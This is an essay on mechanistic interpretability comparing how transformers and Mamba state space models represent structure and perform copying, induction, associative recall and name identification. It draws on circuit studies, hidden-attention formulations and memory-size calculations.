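They start from how often two months occur near each other, compared with what their separate frequencies would predict. To a good approximation, this depends only on the number of months between them. April and June then have the same value as October and December, and each row of the 12 × 12 table of values is a shifted copy of the row above. The main patterns in such a table are sine and cosine waves. A method like word2vec, which in effect keeps the strongest patterns, therefore gives month $n$ coordinates proportional to

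$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{12}\right)$$

and these twelve points lie on a circle. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. In word embeddings, the circle even survived when they removed every sentence containing two months, because many other words also depend on the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and derives a sphere for the positions of objects in the night sky.

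Finding that a transformer and a Mamba both represent the months in a circle is therefore poor evidence that they process text alike, since word2vec, which has no layers, does so too. But a network won't necessarily learn the structure even when the text has the right statistics. For example, the original LSTM did worse than word2vec on last digits, though both were trained on the same 10 billion tokens.

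Architecture may also affect how compactly a model stores what it learns. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated artificial text from five independent hidden processes. Tracking every combination of their states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes only 10. The transformer's activations settled at about 10, even in a larger version with room for many more. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, showed a less clear tendency to use few dimensions, but they recovered the same geometry for each process, so the LSTM's trouble with numbers does not extend to every kind of structure.

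These results suggest some controls that take little compute for any similarity between Pythia and Mamba. If word frequencies alone reproduce the similarity, as they do the peaks in the number spectrum, it is almost no evidence about either architecture. If word2vec trained on the same text reproduces it, co-occurrence is probably a sufficient explanation. Word frequencies and co-occurrence are not enough to make last digits as readable as they are in transformers and Mamba-2. The LSTM experiment suggests that this also depends partly on residual connections and doesn't require attention.

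There is much less evidence about layers beyond the embeddings. Fu and colleagues trained only transformers on altered text, and their controlled comparisons of architectures cover only the embeddings. Training both architectures on the same altered texts and probing their later layers would show whether attention and recurrence depend on the same signals in the text.

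## How each architecture copies and recalls from context

To repeat a phrase from earlier in the text, a model has to find the phrase and carry information forward from it, whereas it can look up a number's embedding without using any other token. Transformers copy the phrase with attention, while Mamba has only its short convolution and recurrent state. Copying is therefore a good test of whether two models that predict the same token also compute it in the same way.

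The simplest form of copying is induction. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, the model predicts B. For example, if a text mentions Zelda Quimby, the model predicts "Quimby" the next time "Zelda" appears. Induction also works on random sequences of tokens, where facts memorised during training don't help.

### Induction with two attention heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how transformers do this with two heads in different layers:

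1. At B, a previous-token head attends to the token just before and copies information about A into B's residual stream.
2. At the second A, an induction head searches for a position that holds the information "the previous token was A". It finds B and copies it, which raises the model's score for B as the next token.

One attention layer is not enough to copy B after the second A. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A have no information in common at first, so a head at the second A cannot identify B until a head in an earlier layer has marked it.

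We can write an idealised version as a formula. Let $e_t$ be the embedding of the token at position $t$. After the previous-token head has run, position $j$ holds both $e_j$ and $e_{j-1}$. The induction head compares the current token with each stored $e_{j-1}$ and copies the matching $e_j$:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{j \le t} \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(\beta\, e_{j-1} \cdot e_t\big)\, e_j$$

A large $\beta$ makes the attention sharp. In the sequence "K 4 M 7 K", only the 4 comes after a K, so the head puts nearly all its weight there and outputs 4.

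### Induction in Mamba-130M

Wang and colleagues looked for the corresponding circuit in Mamba-130M using path patching on random sequences. Each condition had 128 sequences, with the two As between 8 and 128 tokens apart. They measured the change in B's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If another token's logit stays the same, a drop of 9 in B's logit divides the odds of B against that token by about 8,000.

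They worked backwards from the output. To find the layer that stores B, they replaced each layer's recurrent state just before the second A with the state from a sequence that had a different token in place of B. They then looked for the position where B had entered that state, and finally for the tokens that the short convolution had combined there.

| What they replaced | Position | Change in B's logit |
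|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state, layer 17 | just before the second A | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| Recurrent state, layer 20 | just before the second A | −0.7 to −2.0 |
| Convolution output, layer 17 | the token after B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Convolution output, layer 17 | A, B, or two or three tokens after B | −0.3 to +0.5 |
| Convolution input, layer 17, from a text with a different B | B | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| Convolution input, layer 17, from a text with a different A | A | −8.3 to −11.4 |
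| Convolution input, layer 17, from a text with a different A | B | −1.5 to +0.7 |

Layer 17 (of layers 0 to 23) does most of the recall. Its short convolution joins tokens A and B at the token after B, and the recurrent state stores the pair until A appears again. The convolution could have joined the pair one token earlier, at B. Wang and colleagues call this delay the off-by-one motif and do not know why it happens.

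The circuit's outline is clearer than its details. Wang and colleagues describe the states of layers other than 17 and 20 as mostly irrelevant, but when the two As were 64 or 128 tokens apart, patching layer 12 lowered B's logit by about 2, more than patching layer 20 did. At a distance of 32 tokens, replacing one input to layer 17's state had almost twice the effect of replacing the whole state (16.8 versus 8.7), which is odd because the state should contain whatever that input contributed. The two measurements may have used different random sequences.

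They also did not patch the vector $C_t$ that reads the state at the second A. But changing the first A lowered B's logit about as much as changing B did, so retrieval must depend on a match between the two As.

Similarity scores are much weaker evidence for induction. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compares Mamba's recurrent states at matching positions in repeated sequences, finds high cosine similarity, and treats this as evidence that Mamba recognises the repetition. But two states computed just after the same tokens would probably be similar even in a model that could not use them to predict anything.

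### The same computation as a formula

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, construct a one-layer Mamba that recalls by design. They remove the gate, the nonlinearities and the residual connection, and set the decay so that the state forgets nothing. The rest works as follows:

1. The short convolution combines each token with the one before, giving $x_t = (e_{t-1}, e_t)$.
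2. The layer writes this pair into the state under the address $B_t = e_{t-1}$, so that $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t B_t^\top$.
3. At the query, the layer reads the state with $C_t = e_t$ and keeps only the second half of the result.

(Here $B_t$ and $C_t$ are Mamba's write and read vectors, not tokens.) The output is

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{j \le t} \big(e_{j-1} \cdot e_t\big)\, e_j$$

This is the transformer's formula without the softmax. With "K 4 M 7 K", the only nonzero term is again the 4.

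If every token in the vocabulary has its own dimension, recall is perfect. Realistic models have far fewer dimensions than tokens, so embeddings overlap slightly and each stored pair adds some noise to the answer. Koren and colleagues also checked trained models and found no visible structure in the recurrent state, but when they projected it back onto the vocabulary using the model's weights, it closely matched the table of pairs in the prompt.

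### Associative recall in seven architectures

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer models on a task called associative recall. Each prompt lists 32 key-value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model has to give that key's value. For example, after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3. The vocabulary had 8,192 keys and values in total, and the models saw about 100,000 training examples.

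To find out how the models solved it, Arora and colleagues changed the relevant key in the prompt, which made the model fail. They then restored the original activation at a single position between the two layers. There are three informative positions:

- If restoring the value token repairs the answer, the first layer has stored the key there, as in a transformer's induction circuit.
- If restoring the repeated key at the end (the query) repairs it, the first layer has already found the answer.
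- If restoring the original key repairs it, the second layer does all the work.

These are the probabilities that models of width 256 gave to the correct answer, in percent:

| Architecture | Original prompt | Key changed | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
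| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Two other designs, H3 and BaseConv, stayed below 10% at every width. Based, which Arora and colleagues count as an SSM, alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

The transformer and Based store each key at the position of its value and retrieve the pair in the second layer. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena have the answer at the query position after one layer, with no sign of a stored pair in the residual stream. Arora and colleagues called this direct retrieval, and they write in their abstract that these SSMs seem to form the association only at the last position.

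Single-layer models behaved as expected under this account. One-layer Mamba reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the two-layer version, while a one-layer transformer failed to learn the task.

In a further experiment, Arora and colleagues restored activations inside the Mamba layers, at the output of the short convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned enough of the task to test, the first layer's convolution had moved the key's information to the token after the value, where the next pair begins. In the tenth, the second layer's convolution had moved it to the value itself. They therefore concluded that Mamba performs induction after all, but with both steps inside one layer. The intermediate step does not appear in the residual stream because the pair goes from the convolution straight into the recurrent state.

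### Removing the short convolution

If the convolution forms the pairs, Mamba should fail without it. Arora and colleagues shortened the convolution's window from four tokens to three, two and one, then removed the convolution. Mamba still learned associative recall with a two-token window, but not with a one-token window, which contains only the current token, or with no convolution.

Recall succeeds with a two-token window, so it doesn't require the off-by-one motif of writing one token late. At the token after B, this window reaches B but not A, so a single layer must join the pair at B, as Koren and colleagues' circuit does. Mamba seems to learn to write one token late when its window is long enough.

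Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested the convolution in one-layer models whose recurrent states all had 1,024 numbers. With 32 pairs in the prompt, recall accuracy was:

| Architecture | With convolution | Without | Without, best learning rate tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 0.592 | 0.151 | 0.172 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.983 | 0.518 | 0.870 |

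The convolution made a similar difference in both architectures at the standard learning rate. But a higher learning rate recovered most of what Gated DeltaNet lost without the convolution. With both versions tuned, the gap shrank to about 0.13. Tuning did little for Mamba-2. One possible reason is that a new token in Gated DeltaNet can change part of what earlier tokens wrote to the state, depending on how similar their keys are, so neighbouring tokens can interact inside the recurrence. Mamba-2 only scales down its old state and adds to it.

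Boesch and Wee also cite work by Okpekpe and Orvieto, who recovered much of Mamba's recall without the convolution by tuning the learning rate. Boesch and Wee's own result doesn't settle the disagreement, because their simplified Mamba-2 implementation trains less well than the official one. The convolution clearly makes recall easier to learn, but Mamba may not need it.

A second task from Arora and colleagues supports this view. In associative treecall, a random grammar generates each document, and the model has to name the parent of a given symbol. The parent can be several tokens away, and the distance varies. An everyday equivalent is to read "John had chicken and Mary had pork" and then complete "The chicken was eaten by". A fixed window of a few tokens is poorly suited to this task because the name and the food may not be close together.

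Mamba learned treecall without a convolution, though not quite as well as with one. At width 256 it scored 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based. Removing the convolution also changed how Mamba solved the task. Restoring the value token between the layers repaired most of the answer, so Mamba had learned a two-layer circuit like the transformer's, with a recurrent state in place of the previous-token head.

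Mamba could in principle do the same for associative recall. A large step size at each key would clear the state, leaving only that key when the value arrives, and the layer could then write both into the value's residual stream. Mamba without a convolution therefore probably fails because it does not learn this solution, rather than because the architecture cannot express it.

### Is it the same algorithm?

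Wang and colleagues say that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, while Arora and colleagues' first experiment found different mechanisms. The two findings describe different levels of detail:

| | Transformer | Mamba-130M, trained on text | Small Mamba, trained on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What joins A and B | a previous-token head | the short convolution | the short convolution |
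| Where they meet | at B | one token after B | one token after B in 9 of 10 models |
| What retrieves B | an induction head in a later layer | the recurrent state of the same layer | the recurrent state, usually of the same layer |

In all three columns, the model joins neighbouring tokens, stores the pair, and uses A to retrieve B. The algorithm is the same in this sense, and Koren and colleagues' formula makes the resemblance precise for an idealised Mamba. The columns differ in their components, the number of layers and the position of the stored pair.

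Wang and colleagues' measurements include a version of Arora and colleagues' result. When they replaced layer 17's input at B with the input from a text with a different A, B's logit hardly changed. In a transformer, the same replacement should lower B's logit substantially, because B's residual stream already contains the information about A when the induction head reads it. The evidence therefore supports the weak form of the universality hypothesis for induction, in which models share an algorithm but encode its steps differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is qualitative, with no numerical measure of how similar two circuits are.

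Larger models seem to use a related two-step method for longer passages. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied multiple-choice questions, where a model has to find the letter of the right answer in the prompt. A head they call the gather head condenses each answer option into the option's last token. An aggregate head then reads these summaries and passes the right one to the end of the prompt. In a pruned version of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, disabling either head reduced accuracy on the MMLU benchmark from 66% to about 25%, the level of random guessing, without hurting the model's score on tests of general knowledge.

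Bick and colleagues found the same division of labour in two state space models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. Falcon-Mamba is the more convincing case, because Llamba was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B and might have inherited the mechanism from it.

They noticed that this seemed to contradict the direct retrieval Arora and colleagues reported, and suggested that small models trained on artificial tasks may learn mechanisms that large language models don't use. Arora and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that an answer option is often too long for the short convolution, so Mamba may have to gather it through the recurrent state, as it did in treecall.

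### Finding the right name

Indirect object identification (IOI) requires more than copying the token that followed last time. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a different team from the one that studied Mamba, traced how the transformer GPT-2 small does this. They found 26 attention heads in seven groups, three of which do the main work:

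1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has appeared before.
2. At the last token, S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Previous-token and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers take over if a researcher disables the usual ones.

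Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied the task in Mamba-370M, which has 48 layers. They used prompts with three names because the version with two was too easy and gave misleading results. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, and the model has to name Lucas as the recipient. The model chose the right name about 96% of the time.

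Replacing layer 39's input with one from a prompt with different names, or removing its output, changed the answer more than doing the same to almost any other layer. Only layer 0 was as important in these tests. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then stopped every layer from moving the relevant information between tokens, and let layers do so again one at a time until accuracy recovered to about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every minimal set of layers they found. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, so it seems to mostly process each name without moving information between tokens.

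Ensign and Garriga-Alonso next examined how layer 39 receives the names. Its short convolution has separate weights for each position in its window, so they could patch the positions one at a time. The important input came from the previous token, which means the name enters the recurrent state one position late. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay on this task in Mamba-130M. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also found that the weights for the most distant position were all zero, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code, so this model's convolution reaches back two tokens instead of three. If the same is true of Mamba-130M, its induction circuit uses the convolution's full reach, since A is two tokens behind the position where it is combined with B.

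They also changed the answer by editing layer 39's representation of a name. They averaged the inputs to the layer's recurrence just after each name, using 50 to 100 examples per name and position. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's switched the model's preference to the new name more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the layer represents names as directions that add together.

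An average taken from one of the first three names worked at any of those three positions, but much less well for the fourth and fifth names, which repeat earlier ones. The convolution in layer 39 covers too little of the text to detect this repetition, so an earlier layer must have marked the repeated names. Patching layer 39's output showed that the layer sends the answer almost entirely to the last token.

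| Part of the task | GPT-2 small | Mamba-370M |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting repeated names | duplicate-token and induction heads | an unidentified layer before 39 |
| Excluding them | S-inhibition heads | not known |
| Bringing the answer to the last token | name-mover heads, mainly in layers 9 and 10 of 12 | the recurrent state of layer 39 of 48 |
| Where the model picks up the name | at the name itself | one token later |

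Mamba's layer 39 does roughly what the transformer's name movers do, at a similar relative depth. Both models treat repeated names differently from new ones, but we can't yet say whether they exclude repeated names in the same way, because the middle of Mamba's circuit hasn't been identified. Layer 15 is an obvious candidate for part of it, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso leave its role and the layers that decode the answer after layer 39 for later work.

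The two circuits also differ in resolution. An attention head is a small part of a layer, whereas layer 39 is a whole layer with many parallel channels. It could contain several mechanisms, including something like GPT-2's backup or negative heads, and patching the whole layer would not separate them.

### A cost of the convolution

To store B under A, a model has to distinguish "A then B" from "B then A". The short convolution can do this because it has different weights for different positions. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* that the same property makes it hard for Mamba to recognise patterns that should match in either order.

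In the first task, each sequence contains a number followed by two symbols that change it. For example, symbol 3 subtracts 2 and symbol 4 subtracts 8, so "3 4" would normally subtract 10. In the training data, however, "3 4" subtracts 6, and "4 3" never appears. A model that applies the symbols one after the other will subtract 10 for "4 3", while one that treats "4 3" the same as "3 4" will subtract 6.

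When Mamba learned a consistent rule, it almost always subtracted 10. The recurrence contributed little, since the answers hardly changed when Chen and colleagues blocked the paths through it from the number and symbols to later tokens. When they inserted the convolution's output from a "4 3" sequence into sequences with other symbols, the model nearly always gave the "4 3" answer.

When all the convolution's weights were then set to 1, Mamba began to favour subtracting 6. This follows almost directly from arithmetic, because equal weights give "3 4" and "4 3" the same sum once both symbols are in the window. A more informative result is that adding a convolution to a transformer gave it a similar preference for applying the symbols in sequence.

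Their second task gave the models five orderings of the same three numbers, followed by one of the five in reverse. The model had to identify which ordering had been reversed. Random tokens separated the reversed copy from the rest, so the convolution alone could not reach back to the answer. Mamba learned the training examples perfectly but was at chance on new ones, while a two-layer transformer solved the task. Mamba did better than the transformer after Chen and colleagues let the original tokens bypass the convolution and added positional embeddings, which encode each token's position.

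They made both changes together, so we can't attribute the improvement to the bypass alone. In the first task, positional information was enough to make one Mamba model treat the two orders as equivalent, even with its usual convolution. So the convolution contributes to the bias, but the lack of explicit positions probably does too. All these models were small, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether large Mamba models or hybrids have the same difficulty.

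### What similar activations can hide

As in the Colosseum example, a transformer and a Mamba can have similar activations at the position where they predict a copied word, even though they copy it by different mechanisms. Wolfram and Schein's comparison could not detect such a difference because it uses only the last token of each text. If a text contains "Zelda Quimby" and later "Zelda", a comparison that included the first "Quimby", where the transformer stores "Zelda" for later use, would be more likely to reveal the difference.

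A linear probe might still miss this difference, because Mamba's convolution also mixes "Zelda" into its output at "Quimby", and some of that output goes into the residual stream. A probe could therefore find "Zelda" at "Quimby" in both models, even though only the transformer uses the copy stored there.

A model's accuracy may not reveal which mechanism it uses. Mamba did well on treecall with or without its convolution, but used a different circuit in each case. Accuracy on new examples does not reliably distinguish the mechanisms either. When Arora and colleagues held back 20% of the possible question-answer pairs in treecall, the transformer's accuracy fell from 95.6% on familiar pairs to 68.1% on new ones. Mamba also generalised to some extent, and used the same mechanism for familiar and new pairs. Arora and colleagues concluded that the transformer's form of induction was not inherently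 more general than Mamba's direct retrieval.

Patching can distinguish these mechanisms only if researchers patch in the right place. Arora and colleagues patched between layers, which correctly showed that the answer was present after one Mamba layer but missed the induction inside that layer. A circuit study of Mamba should patch the convolution's output and the recurrent state as well as the residual stream, and should include the token after each item of interest.

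## Comparing the recurrent state with attention

Most comparisons between Pythia and Mamba use the residual stream, which shows what each layer has read from its memory of earlier tokens but not what else that memory holds.

Attention's keys and values are hard to compare directly with Mamba's recurrent state, because they grow with the length of the text while the state has a fixed size. Ali and colleagues make the two comparable by rewriting Mamba's recurrence as a set of weights on earlier tokens, much as attention does.

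### From recurrence to attention weights

Take a single channel of a Mamba layer, with an empty state at the start. Applying the update $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ three times gives

$$h_1 = B_1x_1, \qquad h_2 = A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2, \qquad h_3 = A_3A_2B_1x_1 + A_3B_2x_2 + B_3x_3$$

Each earlier input is still in the sum, multiplied by every decay since it arrived. The layer reads the state with $C_t$, so its output is a weighted sum over all tokens so far:

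$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \tilde\alpha_{t,j}\,x_j, \qquad \tilde\alpha_{t,j} = C_t\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} A_k\Big)B_j$$

This has the same form as the output of an attention head. Ali and colleagues call the weights $\tilde\alpha_{t,j}$ hidden attention.

For a scalar example, let $B$ and $C$ equal 1 at every token. These are the weights at the third token:

| Decay | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
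| 0.5 at every token | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5, but 0.1 at the third token | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |

The third token sets a stronger decay, which reduces the weight of everything before it. In a real Mamba layer the effect is larger, because the step size $\Delta_t$ controls both the decay and the strength of writing. If the learned matrix $A$ is −1, a step size of 0.69 gives a decay of 0.5, and a step size of 2.3 gives a decay of 0.1. The third token therefore also writes 3.3 times as strongly as the second, so its weight is 33 times the second token's instead of 10 times.

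Softmax weights are nonnegative and sum to one, but the weights in the table sum to 1.75 and 1.15, and weights computed this way can be negative. Attention also compares tokens $t$ and $j$ directly, whereas $\tilde\alpha_{t,j}$ also depends on every token between them through the decays.

The most important difference for recall is that Mamba has less freedom to change its weights later. In the scalar case, the ratio between the first two weights is

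$$\frac{\tilde\alpha_{t,1}}{\tilde\alpha_{t,2}} = \frac{A_2B_1}{B_2}$$

which does not depend on $t$. Once the second token has arrived, no later token can make the first one count for more relative to it. An attention head has no such limit, because every new query produces a new set of weights. Real Mamba layers partly avoid the limit by holding several numbers per channel, which $C_t$ can weight differently at each token. In Mamba-2, all the numbers in one head's state share the same decay $a_k$, so the weight becomes

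$$\tilde\alpha_{t,j} = \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} a_k\Big)\,(C_t \cdot B_j)$$

Here $C_t$ acts like a query and $B_j$ like a key. A later token can therefore retrieve information from an earlier one based on its content, but only if the tokens in between have not shrunk the earlier token's contribution to the state too much.

Ali and colleagues plotted these weights for Mamba-130M next to the attention weights of Pythia-160M and found that they looked similar. In both models, links between distant tokens appeared mainly in the deeper layers. But they plotted the absolute values of Mamba's weights and rescaled them, which hides their signs and sizes. They also reported no numerical measure of how similar the two models' weights were.

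### Parts of the layer outside the matrix

The hidden attention matrix in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* describes only the recurrence. It relates $y_t$ to $x_t$, where $x_t$ is the input after the short convolution and $y_t$ is the output before the gate.

The convolution can change which token seems to matter most. In the scalar example with constant decay, suppose each $x_t$ is the average of the current token and the one before. The weights on the original tokens are then 0.375, 0.75 and 0.5, so the largest weight moves from the third token to the second. During induction in Mamba, the convolution joins a pair of tokens one position late, so a map of the recurrence alone would put the weight on the token after the pair.

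The same team corrected this in a follow-up. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write the channel's whole computation as a product of four matrices:

$$H = G\,\tilde\alpha\,Z\,M$$

$M$ applies the convolution, $Z$ the SiLU function and $G$ the gate. Because $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, $Z$ only has to multiply each value $x$ by $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, which is a known number for a given input.

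To measure what each part contributes, Wolf and colleagues used the matrices of a Mamba image model to locate the main object in a picture:

| Version of the matrix | Pixels classified correctly |
|---|---|
| All parts | 79.6% |
| Without SiLU | 79.3% |
| Without the gate | 75.1% |
| Without the convolution | 70.0% |
| Recurrence only | 72.4% |

The convolution and the gate matter, while SiLU hardly does. Leaving out only the convolution gives worse results than leaving out all three parts, so a more complete matrix isn't always better. This test scores maps on how well they outline objects, which is only indirect evidence that they describe the model's computation correctly.

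Another problem is the number of matrices. Pythia-160M has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it has 144 attention matrices per text. Mamba-130M has 24 layers with 1,536 channels each, so it has 36,864. Averaging over channels gives one matrix per layer, but if one channel has a weight of +1 on a token and another has −1, the two weights cancel even though both channels use the token.

### LaTIM

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, avoid this cancellation by combining the channels the way the model does. For each pair of tokens, they compute the vector $T_t(r_j)$ that token $j$ contributes to the layer's output at token $t$, after the gate and the output matrix $W_o$. These vectors sum to the layer's output, and the length of each measures how much its token contributes. This gives one map per layer for both versions of Mamba.

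SiLU's output is hard to split into contributions from each token because SiLU acts on the convolution's sum of several tokens. If two tokens contribute 1 and −1, their sum is 0 and SiLU returns 0. Applying SiLU to each contribution separately gives 0.73 and −0.27, which add up to 0.46. Pitorro and Treviso accept this error because applying SiLU separately was more accurate than the other approximations they tried. Their error score rose from 0.21 in the first third of a 48-layer Mamba-2 to 0.57 in the last third.

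They also retrained the model without SiLU at this point, which makes the decomposition exact. Translation quality hardly changed (a COMET score of 83.3, against 83.4 for the original). But retraining may not be necessary. LaTIM treats the output gate as a fixed number for each input, and Wolf and colleagues' factorisation treats SiLU the same way. Doing both would give an exact sum for the original model, though it would ignore how each token affects those numbers.

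Pitorro and Treviso tested LaTIM on small models trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens. A good map should link each copied token to its source. On a ranking score with a maximum of 1, the best version of LaTIM scored 0.86 for Mamba-2 and 0.47 for Mamba-1, while hidden attention scored 0.49 and 0.36.

They then fine-tuned larger models to translate German into English and compared the maps with word alignments made by people. For Mamba-130M, the error rate was 84% with hidden attention and 46% with LaTIM. MambaLRP, an older method that traces relevance backwards through the whole network, had an error rate of 50%. LaTIM's small lead over MambaLRP may come partly from using only LaTIM's best layer.

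These tests assume that the model links the tokens a person would link. That is reasonable for copying, and the scoring allowed for small shifts in position. In translation, however, a model could produce the right word through less direct links between tokens, and a correct map would then score badly. Deleting the tokens that LaTIM ranks highest and measuring the change in output would test whether the maps reflect the model's behavior.

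### How much each memory holds

We can calculate the size of each memory from the models' configurations. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia 6.9b* lists 32 layers of width 2,560 for Pythia-2.8B, so each layer stores 5,120 numbers per token as keys and values. Mamba-2.8B has 64 layers with 5,120 channels each, and Hugging Face's standard Mamba configuration stores 16 numbers per channel, so each layer's state holds 81,920 numbers.

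For larger models, *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) provides a well-matched transformer, Mamba-2 model and hybrid, each with about 8 billion parameters and trained on the same data. The hybrid has 24 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers, in which groups of heads share keys and values to save memory.

| Model | Keys and values per token, all layers | Recurrent state, all layers | Total at 2,048 tokens |
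|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 163,840 | – | 336 million |
| Mamba-2.8B | – | 5.2 million | 5.2 million |
| 8B transformer | 262,144 | – | 537 million |
| 8B Mamba-2 | – | 58.7 million | 58.7 million |
| 8B hybrid | 8,192 | 25.2 million | 41.9 million |

The table leaves out the few inputs that each Mamba layer stores for its short convolution. Pythia's memory becomes larger than Mamba's after 32 tokens, and the 8B transformer's becomes larger than Mamba-2's after 224. At 4,096 tokens, the hybrid and the pure Mamba-2 store exactly the same amount.

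Ali and colleagues prove that one channel of a selective SSM can express every function that a single attention head can. The result cannot hold for long texts if the state has a fixed size and finite precision, so the theorem must rely on more idealised conditions. An attention head can look up any item in a long list of random values, but a state with a fixed number of bits cannot store a list of unlimited length.

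But size alone is a poor guide to what a model can recall, because the format of the state is more restrictive. A list of 150 ten-digit phone numbers contains about 5,000 bits of information, a tiny fraction of what 58.7 million numbers could store. In this Mamba-2, each head writes to addresses ($B_t$) of 128 numbers, so at most 128 addresses can be fully separate. If a head stores more items than that, some of their addresses must overlap.

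Waleffe and colleagues tested recall by giving models a phonebook and then asking for one person's number. The transformer almost always answered correctly for phonebooks up to its training length of 4,096 tokens. Mamba and Mamba-2 started making mistakes at about 500 tokens. Their wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues call fuzzy memory. Overlapping addresses could produce such errors, though the experiment doesn't test this.

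Other weaknesses shrank with more training. After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 29% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, compared with 46% for the transformer. When the models rated the text of each answer instead of choosing a letter, the scores were 38% and 39%, so Mamba-2 had learned about as much but had trouble linking an answer to its letter. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap on the letter-choice version was 1.4 points, but the phonebook problem remained.

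### State sinks

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) describes a Mamba counterpart to the transformer's attention sink, called the state sink. The step size $\Delta_t$ is unusually large at boundary tokens, such as a newline or the marker that starts a text, so the layer writes these tokens strongly into its state. At a newline, the large step size also erases much of what came before, while at the start of a text there is nothing to erase.

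The two kinds of sink probably have different causes. An attention head must distribute a fixed total weight across tokens, but Mamba's step size doesn't have to be large at any particular token. Attention sinks also add little to other tokens, while a large step size increases a token's contribution to the state.

To locate the state sink, Jiang and Zhang measured the step size of each Mamba-2 head before its final nonlinearity. They called a head a specialist if this value was well above normal only at the start marker, and dual if it was high for two kinds of token. In Mamba-2 2.7B, where the channels of a head share one step size, about 5% of heads were specialists and 35% were dual. In Mamba-1 2.8B, where each channel has its own step size, 29% of channels were specialists and 30% were dual.

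They then removed the specialists' output and measured the loss on the first eight tokens after the start marker. In Mamba-2 2.7B, the loss rose by 1.84 nats more than when they removed random sets of the same size. A rise of that size reduces the probability of the correct token to about a sixth on average. So far, the specialists appear to be responsible for the effect.

However, Jiang and Zhang found that removing the most strongly activated heads raised the loss by 2.40 nats, compared with 1.70 for removing the specialists in the same experiment. These two reasonable ways of finding important heads agreed no more than chance would predict. Only 13 of the 254 heads were in both sets, and two random sets of 254 from the model's 5,120 heads would also share about 13.

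The shared heads might have caused the whole effect, so Jiang and Zhang also removed only the heads unique to each set. The table gives the change in loss compared with random sets of the same size:

| Model and tokens tested | Heads only among the specialists | Heads only among the most active |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, after the start marker | −1.11 | +2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | −1.29 | +3.53 |
| 2.7B, after the start marker | +0.82 | −0.16 |
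| 2.7B, newlines | +6.58 | +1.68 |

In every row, at least one set still had an effect without the shared heads, so those heads cannot be the whole circuit. In the last row, both sets still had an effect. In each of the other three, only one did, and the other seems to have passed the original test because of the 11 to 13 heads the two sets shared. This is good evidence that neither set is the complete circuit, and weaker evidence that the model has two separate circuits.

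A set passes the test if removing it does more damage than removing random heads. Several sets can therefore pass when a computation has several necessary steps, since breaking any of them does this damage, or when many heads each do part of the work. Jiang and Zhang suspect that sharing one step size across a head's channels forces Mamba-2 heads to handle several kinds of token at once. When they grouped Mamba-1's channels at random to imitate heads, the proportions of specialists and dual groups hardly changed, so having fewer units is not enough to explain the difference.

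The step size itself also mattered less than the heads. Changing it in the Mamba-2 specialists altered the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while removing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The step-size change was fairly mild because it left a learned default in place. In Mamba-1, where Jiang and Zhang set the step size to zero, the loss after the start marker rose by 1.7 to 3.0 nats. Still, the Mamba-2 result suggests that a head can be easy to find by its large step size but important for some other reason.

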